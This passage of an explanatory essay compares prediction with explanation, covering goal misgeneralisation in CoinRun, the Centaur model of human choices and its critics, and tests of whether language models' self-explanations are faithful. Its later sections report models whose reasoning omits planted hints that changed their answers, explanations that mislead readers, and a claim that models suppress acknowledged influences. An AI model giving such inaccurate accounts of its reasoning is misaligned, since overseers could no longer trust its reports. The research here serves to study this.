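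Moving the coin refuted the hypothesis that the agent was seeking the coin, but the agent might still have been heading for the wall, because the coin had always been next to one. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured the hypothesis that it had learned to move right. They also found that the part of the system that chose the moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a location. The phrase "the agent's goal" can therefore hide a difference between parts of the same system.

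Langosco and colleagues still needed an assumption about rationality. They count behaviour as goal-directed if an agent with some goal would be more likely to produce it than a device without one. To calculate this, they need to say how an agent with a given goal would behave, and a popular rule assumes that it will probably do what earns more reward. Without some such assumption, the results would fit equally well with an agent that disliked the right-hand end and always chose the worst option by its own standard.

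Later researchers found ways to avoid the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE was trained only on levels with the coin at the end. It kept learning on the new levels without reward information, and went for the coin. These were small networks playing one simple game, so the results are poor evidence of how often current AI systems learn the wrong goal.

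### Is it enough to predict every change?

These examples suggest a compromise, in which predicting the results of a wide enough range of interventions is enough for understanding but predicting ordinary cases is not. Woodward comes close to this view, holding that being able to answer a range of questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different is both necessary and sufficient for explanation. The range can be limited. For example, the amount of water and fertiliser a plant gets can explain its height even though the relationship does not hold at 1,000 °C. He considers explanations deeper when they hold across a wider range of changes. Hitchcock and Woodward give "Bob lashed out at Tom because he was angry" as an example of a real but shallow explanation.

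The compromise is attractive for everyday purposes. If a friend knows what the colleague would do if the bus stopped running, the nursery changed its hours or someone offered him a lift, she seems to have missed nothing about why he leaves at 5:10. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* recommends a similar approach for research, combining systematic experiments with flexible models and testing whether the results generalise.

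The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed the related criterion that a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure. De Regt says that intelligibility depends on the scientists and their circumstances, and that theories can be intelligible in other ways.

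Someone can forecast correctly without meeting de Regt's criterion. A computer that simulated every atom in the colleague's body, much as Dennett's Martian does, could correctly predict when he would leave after any change to the timetable, but its operator might have no idea of the answer until the simulation finished. The friend who knows about the bus can see at once that a strike will change his plans. But her account could still be false, because she would draw the same conclusion even if he really left for the nursery. A better version of the compromise would therefore require both correct forecasts and a grasp of why they follow.

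Even this version faces several objections. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) points out that Woodward's early account doesn't show why a psychological explanation would ever be better than a physical one. If explanations are good because they answer questions about what would have happened, the atom-by-atom simulation should be the best explanation of the colleague's departure, even though it doesn't mention the bus.

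An intervention can also fail to reveal a reason when an agent has two and either would be enough, as may be true of Davidson's poisoner. If the colleague also wants to avoid the man on the late shift, he may still leave at 5:10 after the company withdraws the bus, and the observer may wrongly conclude that catching it was never one of his reasons for leaving. Woodward sets such cases aside in both papers because he is explaining general patterns, not single events.

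Something can also make a difference to what people do without being their reason for doing it, as the climber's wish to be rid of the other man did. A defender of the compromise could ask about more changes, such as whether the climber would have tightened his grip if letting go had put himself in danger. The answer would help distinguish a nervous accident from a decision, though it might not settle every case.

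It may also be impossible to change one reason without changing others. Woodward expects the parts of a causal system, like those of a machine, to be separately changeable, at least in the simple systems he discusses, but beliefs and desires often aren't. If the colleague stopped wanting to collect his daughter on time, he would probably have changed in many other ways, so his behaviour afterwards would be poor evidence of why he left before the change.

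In Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the policy already includes the person's response to every change in his surroundings, so separating the rational man from the man of habit would require changing what he wants without changing how he chooses. If he began to want a long wait, the rational man would leave at a different time, and the man of habit would leave at the same time as before. This change is easy to make in a program with a labelled list of rewards, but in a brain or a neural network, researchers would first have to find the part that represents what the agent wants. If the agent always chose the option to which that part assigned the lowest number, they would still have to decide whether it was acting against its wishes or whether the numbers measured how much it wanted to avoid each option.

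## Models that predict human choices

In 2017 the psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall urged their field to care more about prediction and less about explanation. They argued that psychologists had produced intricate theories of what causes behaviour but could rarely predict what anyone would do. They recommended testing models on held-out data, as machine-learning researchers do, and thought better prediction would eventually lead to better understanding. In 2021 Hofman and colleagues recommended combining prediction and explanation. Since then, psychologists have used a single language model to predict people's choices in many different experiments, and they disagree about how much this reveals about why people choose as they do.

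### Centaur and Psych-101

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best known of these systems. Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by just over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. In one experiment, the text describes the participant's task, which is to choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, then records that she pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's own numbers fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones, which they adjusted to predict only the participants' responses and not the rest of the text.

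Centaur takes in the instructions and everything a participant has seen, done and been told so far, and gives a probability for each possible next response. A specialised cognitive model is much simpler. Many psychologists model choices between slot machines with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which a person keeps an estimate *V* of what each machine pays and corrects it after each reward *r*:

```
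new V = old V + α × (r − old V)
```

If the estimate for machine B is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the machine pays 1, the new estimate is 0.75. A second formula turns the estimates into probabilities of choosing each machine, so that the person usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The rule may be wrong, but it specifies what the person keeps track of, whereas nobody can read such a specification off Centaur's billions of numbers.

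Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the participant's actual choice, so lower is better. A probability of 80% scores 0.22, and a probability of 20% scores 1.61. Centaur averaged 0.44, the specialised models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, and the specialised models gave it 57%. Centaur scored better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them.

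Other tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. One gave a familiar task a new story, in which participants travelled by magic carpet instead of by spaceship. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. Another added a third slot machine to a task that Centaur had been trained on with only two, and Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. Centaur also predicted answers to logic questions from a law-school admission test better than Llama did, though Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning. These tests are harder than ordinary held-out prediction because the situation has changed as well as the people.

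The comparison with the specialised models was not entirely fair. Binz and colleagues fitted each of them once, to all the training participants together. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually fit such models to each individual, so fitting them to everyone at once puts them at a disadvantage. Centaur can pick up a participant's habits from her earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues withheld those choices in two experiments, one on gambles and one on taking money now or later, Centaur did only about as well as the specialised models. At least in those experiments, its advantage came from knowing the participant's earlier choices.

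### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 turns they swap without warning. A participant plays the better machine for 50 turns, notices a few turns after the swap that it is paying less often, and plays the other one for the rest of a 100-turn session. An observer who always predicts that she will repeat her last choice will be wrong once in 99 predictions. But someone who used that rule to play the game would stay on the first machine to the end. The rule leaves out the participant's reason for switching, which is that she is trying to win.

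Namazova and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish predicting people's choices from generating human-like behaviour. When Centaur played the swapping game using its own earlier choices, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine throughout. The original Llama was worse at predicting the choices in this task, which came from a simulated learner rather than from people, but it adapted more like a learner would. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants have to work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this test, and it made many more errors than people do.

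Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play, with better results. In the "horizon task", which varies how many turns a participant has left, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that its choices did not respond to the number of remaining turns as people's do. The two findings partly conflict, but a player can earn a human-like total without adjusting to the number of turns left, so the total is weak evidence that Centaur explores for the reason people do.

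Namazova and colleagues don't object to opaque models as such. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and chemists find it very useful. A simulated participant could be useful in the same way, for instance to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone, provided it behaved like a real one.

### A model without a theory

Other psychologists think that Centaur would explain little even if it behaved perfectly. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) praise Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Binz and colleagues did not give the model severe tests, meaning tests on the particular effects that theories of the mind have to account for. They also argue that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition, and that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, which they consider the main goal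 of cognitive science.

Some evidence supports the second complaint. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report in Science (2025), Bowers's team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It could also be prompted to give a reaction time of one millisecond. Psych-101 includes a test of memory for digits, and Centaur predicted people's answers in it better than the specialised model did. So it had learned to predict people's answers for lists of ordinary length without acquiring the memory limit that produces those answers. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, note that everything in a language model's input stays available to it, which amounts to an almost unlimited working memory.

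Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur "isn't even wrong" and leads towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". They say that a theory of cognition rules out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory, for example, allows people to remember longer lists better than shorter ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. But if people did behave like that, researchers could fine-tune a language model on the data just as easily. And if Centaur had predicted no better than chance, nobody would have known whether to blame the data, the training method or the design of the network.

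This is a good objection to the method, but the trained model does rule some things out. In one study, participants predicted moves in simple economic games. Like the human participants, Centaur was much better at predicting human players (64% correct) than an artificial player (35%). But Centaur learned this pattern from data about people, and the pattern doesn't explain why people predict human players better. Binz and colleagues would accept some of this, since they describe Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition and say that somebody still has to turn it into one.

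They also compared the model's internal activity with brain scans of people doing one of the tasks, and found that Centaur's activity predicted the participants' brain activity better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues reply that the brain and the model may both just reflect the structure of the task. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that models with no training on the task could also match brain activity closely. Some language models given only a description of the task's structure also fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from matching outputs that a machine works as people do.

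*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) cites a model that researchers trained on orbits generated from Newton's laws. The model predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that it had not learned the laws. Nobody has equivalent laws of human behaviour to compare a model against.

### What the predictions depend on

A forecaster can't be relying on a participant's reasons if the forecasts are just as good without any information about what she was trying to do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by changing the text that they gave Centaur. They used the four tasks on which it had done best and tried three changes:

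- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each turn.
- They replaced the instructions with a false one, which demanded the answer J every time.
- They deleted everything except the participant's key presses.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of the four when it was given only key presses. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the tasks and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also found that it did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it was making some use of the text they removed.

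The result with missing instructions is less damaging than it sounds. In one task, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The record of each turn describes the tree, names the garden, and gives the participant's answer and the points she earned. If she rejected the tree, the record also gives the points she would have earned by planting it. Anyone who read a few turns could work out most of the instructions.

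The false instruction is also a poor test of understanding. Centaur is meant to predict the choices of a participant who never saw that instruction and often pressed other keys. A human forecaster who read "always answer J" and then a long record of someone often pressing other keys would sensibly ignore the instruction.

Predicting from key presses alone is the stronger evidence. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur could beat specialised models without any description of the task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when the earlier choices were removed. But past choices can be informative for two reasons. People have habits, such as repeating or alternating keys, and their choices also reflect what they have learned. Someone who keeps pressing B, for example, has probably found that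 B brings rewards. In the second case the key presses are like the coat the colleague puts on before leaving the office. They are a good sign of what the person is about to do because they result from her reasons, but they don't reveal what those reasons are.

In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks were too few to refute the broader programme, but that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

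Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, took up that burden. They trained fourteen models of their own on Psych-101, the largest with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and removed information from the text step by step. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

```
share retained = (chance score − score with reduced text)
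                 / (chance score − score with full text)
```

With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.50 with the full text and 0.60 with the reduced text, it has kept 0.09 out of 0.19, or a little under half. Averaged over eight models and 27 experiments, the results were:

| Text given to the model | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
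| Placeholders such as "some points" in place of what participants saw and were told | −0.12 |
| Only a minimal instruction and the participant's choices | −0.26 |

Most of the loss comes from removing the content of the stimuli and the feedback. In their summary, Oh and Gobet say that this step destroys 75.7% of what the models had learned, but that figure is the step's share of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26. The step removes all of the models' remaining advantage and leaves them worse than guessing.

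They also shuffled the earlier turns. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the order of turns carries no information, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In a task where people choose between money now and money later, each offer depends on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that had only learned to continue sequences of key presses would probably have responded to shuffling similarly in both tasks.

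Both studies found that instructions matter little. Their results differ when models are given only past choices. Centaur did well on two of Liu and Ding's tasks, while Oh and Gobet's models did worse than guessing on average. These results may be compatible, because Liu and Ding compared Centaur with specialised models on its four best tasks, whereas Oh and Gobet compared smaller models with chance on 27 tasks. Past choices could be enough in a few tasks and useless in most. The studies' conclusions do conflict. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur relies on superficial cues, while Oh and Gobet infer that models of this kind mostly use what the participants saw and were told. Oh and Gobet's view of the method in general is better supported because they tested a wider range of tasks, but they did not run the test on Centaur itself.

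Some of the loss they found may come from the unfamiliarity of the reduced text rather than the missing content. A model that only lacked information could score zero on this measure by guessing. Scores below zero mean that the reduced text misled the models, perhaps because they had never trained on anything like it.

Model size mattered mainly for new experiments. On held-out participants from Psych-101, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur, but only with a higher "adapter rank" than Centaur's, a setting that lets fine-tuning change a model in more complex ways. On 18 experiments from outside the collection, the larger models were clearly better. Without training on Psych-101, one 14-billion-parameter model did at least as well on these 18 experiments as eleven of the fourteen models trained on the collection,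 although all fourteen had beaten it on Psych-101 itself. Much of what the small models learned was evidently specific to the 160 experiments in Psych-101 and did not help them predict people's choices elsewhere.

### Using a predictor to find an explanation

Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and don't claim that the models explain anything. The estimate indicates how much a theory has left to account for. When a theory fails to predict a choice, either it has missed something or the person chose more or less at random. If a powerful predictor gets the same choice right, the theory has missed something. Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths turned this idea into a method in 2020 and called it scientific regret minimisation. The method normally requires a very large dataset from the experiment in question to train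 the predictor. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur as the predictor, on a study with fewer than 100 participants.

In that study, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts rated them positively (1) or not (0). The experts differed in reliability, and a typical choice looked like this:

| | Expert 1 (90%) | Expert 2 (80%) | Expert 3 (70%) | Expert 4 (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
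| Product A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The psychologists who ran the study had considered three strategies. A person might add up the ratings and give reliable experts more weight, count the positive ratings, or follow the best expert who rates the products differently. Binz and colleagues gave the participants' choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, and asked it to explain them. One of its proposed explanations was that people combine two of the strategies by counting the positive ratings and, if the products tie, following the best expert.

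To compare this strategy with the others, they used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

```
AIC = 2k − 2 ln L
```

Here *L* is the probability that the model gives to the observed choices at its best-fitting parameter values, and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. A lower score is better. The term 2*k* penalises flexibility, because a model with more parameters can fit chance patterns. An extra parameter lowers the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

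DeepSeek-R1's strategy had an AIC of 181.7, better than all three original strategies. Centaur's was better still, at 72.5, so many of the choices that the strategy missed were predictable. Binz and colleagues looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage over the strategy was greatest. In all ten, as in the table above, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert. In the table, the strategy predicts B, which has three positive ratings to A's two, but the participant chose A.

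The rule that the best expert matters only in a tie was evidently too strict. Binz and colleagues replaced it with a weighted average:

```
score = σ × (best-expert score) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)
```

For the best-expert score, positive ratings from the four experts count as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Product A gets 1.125 and product B gets 0.875. If a participant's σ is 0.5, the totals are 1.56 for A and 1.94 for B, and she will probably choose B. If it is 0.9, they are 1.21 and 1.09, and she will lean towards A. This model had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. The small difference means little, because it is unclear how many parameters to count for a network not fitted to these participants.

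Centaur's forecasts clearly helped by picking out ten choices worth examining, which nobody could have separated from the random ones by eye. But the explanation came from the researchers, who still had to see what those choices had in common. They also seem to have scored the new model on the same choices that led them to it, so a test on new participants would be more convincing.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two shortcuts and do not weigh the experts' ratings, but their equation doesn't support this contrast. Both parts of the score are sums over the four experts, so their average is also a weighted sum. When σ is 0.9, the experts' weights are 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. A participant who trusted the four experts in those proportions, without ever thinking of counting ratings or following the best expert, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The results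 do count against the weights that the original study assumed (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), but they leave open whether the participants were combining shortcuts or weighing opinions.

### What would count as explaining a decision

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, tries to say what is missing in such cases. He separates three claims that researchers might make for a language model, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

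1. *Decision prediction*: the model captures patterns in what people choose. Accuracy on held-out choices supports this.
2. *Rationale generation*: the model produces plausible accounts of why people choose as they do. Readers' or experts' judgements of those accounts support this.
3. *Decision explanation*: the model's account correctly identifies something that produced or shaped the decision.

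Wang's main point is that a system can predict a person's choice and explain it convincingly without identifying the person's reasons. For example, it could predict that someone will turn down a bet and say they are afraid of losing, when that fear might have nothing to do with their decision. Even an explanation that accurately described how the model reached its prediction could be wrong about the person.

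He sets four requirements for the top rung. Researchers must state what the account is meant to get right, such as a preference, a strategy or the information a person attended to. They must show that a system which only predicts and then invents reasons would have failed the same test. Their evidence must suit the claim, which usually means an intervention or a measurement of the process, such as eye movements or response times. Their conclusion must not go beyond the task and the people they tested.

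Wang's own example is a model that explains choices between gambles by aversion to losses. Suppose a woman is given £100 and then turns down a coin toss that would win her £110 or lose her £100. She may dislike losses in particular, or risk in general. Researchers could offer her the same final amounts without mentioning a loss: £100 for certain, or an even chance of £210 or nothing. If she now takes the gamble, aversion to losses is the better explanation, because the risk is the same. If she refuses again, a general dislike of risk would explain both answers. A system that explains her choice after learning it could produce a fluent story either way, so researchers would need to get its explanation before making the second offer.

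The ladder is a useful corrective and fits the evidence on Centaur well, but it does not really separate prediction from explanation. The test with the reworded gamble also requires a prediction, though a harder one that must be derived from the stated account. Someone who agrees with Dennett could accept all four requirements and say that an account that keeps passing such tests correctly states the person's reasons, because there is nothing more to find. Someone who agrees with Davidson would say that the tests are good evidence about a cause, but that this evidence could still be misleading.

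The top rung also covers more than motivating reasons. Wang says an explanation might identify time pressure or the wording of a question, and these may be only explanatory reasons. If the woman's answer changes with the wording, the wording helps to explain her choice, but she would probably not accept it as her reason. Her reason may be that she could lose £100.

By Wang's standard, the model of the four experts is a good hypothesis but not yet an explanation. Measuring where participants look would help to test it, because two people might choose the same product every time but use different strategies. Someone who follows the best expert can stop reading as soon as she finds an expert who gives the two products different ratings, while someone who weighs all the opinions has to read all eight ratings.

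## Predicting a language model from what it says about itself

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will nearly always produce a plausible explanation. It is hard to check whether the explanation is true, because nobody has a list of the model's real reasons to compare it with. Researchers have therefore proposed checking whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers, a property they call simulatability.

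### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it improves

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues use simulatability to measure faithfulness, which is how well a stated explanation matches what actually produced the output. They argue that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, so it should help a reader predict the model's decisions about similar cases. Their test works like this:

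1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a slightly different question, such as one about an older patient with the same symptoms.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses how the model will answer the new question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
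4. The model answers the new question, and the researchers check both guesses.

They score the explanations by the "normalized simulatability gain":

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
       / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% is also a gain of 0.30. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

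In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described patients, employees or census respondents, and the two people in a pair differed in one or two features. Five models tried to predict the answers of each tested model, and seeing its explanations reduced their errors by 11% to 37% across the 18 models. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a 35% reduction in errors.

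Part of this benefit may have little to do with the model's own criteria, because any sensible explanation might correct the predictors' tendency to expect a new answer whenever the question changed. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 18% after reading the explanation.

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five model families, even when the outside model was stronger, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7%, roughly nine-tenths as much, with those from outside models.

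In some cases, whether the predictors were right depended on which model's explanation they had read. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low pay for her age and education. In the new question, she had a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they had read its own explanation, and wrong when they had read the other model's.

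### The principle of inaction

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The rate was highest for the smallest models and between about 6% and 9% for the leading ones. This count can include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

In one such case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5, which had cited a principle of not actively causing harm,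 also changed its choice.

An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly, while one who guessed that the models would spare the women would have been right both times. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could partly explain one pair of answers. But the dilemmas also had the lowest average gain of any topic (6%), and explanations of these choices made predictions worse for all the Gemma 3 models.

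If a woman says that she never swerves and then swerves, she may have misdescribed her reasons, or she may have failed to live up to a principle she holds. Anscombe's shopper, who buys margarine when butter is on his list, makes the second kind of mistake. GPT-5.2 is harder to excuse this way, because it answered the two questions separately and nothing in the second question referred to the principle.

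### People reading the explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with human readers as well as model judges. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Three language models answered the questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning step by step or by justifying the answer afterwards. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions. Others changed the original question in a controlled way, such as by replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

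In this small study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The model judges benefited more, with accuracy rising by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the judges also decided whether they could infer an answer, so part of the improvement may come from guessing more often.

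The volunteers' notes suggest that readers predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that clearly applied to the follow-up question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that made no difference to the model's answer. One reader saw that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

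Explanations may also help less outside tidy sets of questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B usually misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers larger than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", errors fell from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30.

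Karvonen and colleagues asked two models to explain behaviour of this kind and gave the explanations to five predictors. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the models to give explanations like those their experiments had supported. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

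### Does a helpful explanation state the reason?

An explanation that improves predictions must give the predictor information it lacked or had overlooked, but that information may not be about the model's reasons. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used questions about short Wikipedia passages. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved a judge's predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 percentage points, and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That would help a judge predict that any careful reader would decline to say when the Eastern office opened.

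An explanation can also name the wrong factor and still improve predictions. Suppose a model relies mainly on age to predict which employees will leave, but its explanation cites their time at the company. Young employees have usually not been there long, so someone who believed the explanation would often predict the model's answers correctly. Mayne and colleagues took most of their questions from existing datasets, partly to avoid impossible combinations, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. This was sensible, but features that are correlated in the datasets are often correlated in the test questions too. An experimenter who wanted to know which feature mattered would try to vary them independently.

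A model's explanation of an answer can help someone predict its behaviour without describing how it reached that answer. "I tend to be cautious about medicines" could help someone predict many replies without identifying what in the question prompted a particular one. If a model says that it added two numbers by carrying the one, an observer could use that method to predict its sums even if the model calculated them in another way.

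Conversely, a true explanation may not improve predictions. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. That may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. But to predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a predictor also needs to know the weight it would give for a dollar bill.

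In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had chosen arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. If that was true, it was a complete answer to "why?", like Anscombe's "for no particular reason", but it did not help a predictor. Simulatability therefore measures how useful an explanation is to a particular predictor on particular questions, which is evidence of faithfulness rather than a direct measure of it.

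### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons more directly by planting an influence themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues to prompts, such as a remark suggesting a particular answer. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in the models' step-by-step reasoning. Experimenters can remove the cue and see whether the answer changes, so they know at least one influence that a full account would include.

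Later models reason at length before they answer, and they mention such influences more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a user's opinion. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). These rates depend partly on what counts as acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

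Young also searched for words that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it. That inference goes beyond the evidence, because a model can mention a hint without recognising that the hint changed its answer. Still, someone who reads only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

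*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is possible if the hint works indirectly. Suppose a student hears that the professor favours answer B, looks harder for arguments for B, and finds one that convinces her. That argument may then be her reason for choosing B, even though she would not have found it without hearing the professor's opinion. If she gives only the argument, she leaves out part of the explanation for her answer but may still state her motivating reason correctly.

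This defence doesn't help if the stated consideration made little difference. Karvonen and colleagues asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's fame hadn't changed, so although it may have played some part, it doesn't explain why the model kept choosing that show over the others.

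Training can make models acknowledge hints more often. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. This made the predictions 35 percentage points more accurate for questions with planted hints, but about 2 points more accurate for more general questions. The training also did not carry over to hints *against* an answer. The models may mainly have learned when to add a sentence admitting a hint's influence, which is useful but much narrower than learning to report their reasons.

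### People explaining their own choices

People also leave influences out of their explanations. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), they preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences they thought they saw between the stockings.

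Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced them largely matched the guesses of outsiders who knew only the situation. They concluded that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from common ideas about what influences anyone, rather than by observing their own thinking. On this view, a person's correct account may be correct for the same reason that an outsider's guess is.

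The stockings experiment is weaker evidence about motivating reasons than about causes. Hardly anyone would see being on the right as a reason to choose a pair of stockings, so position was probably not one of people's reasons for choosing. They may really have chosen a pair because it seemed softer, without knowing that its position made it seem so.

Choice-blindness experiments are harder to explain this way. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

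Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared replies written by AI systems. In 200 trials, Wu showed people the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed 9% of these swaps. One person chose a reply about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The swapped reply said that Lucifer *was* a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate. Some people's justifications fit the reply they had originally chosen, so they may have remembered something about it without noticing the swap.

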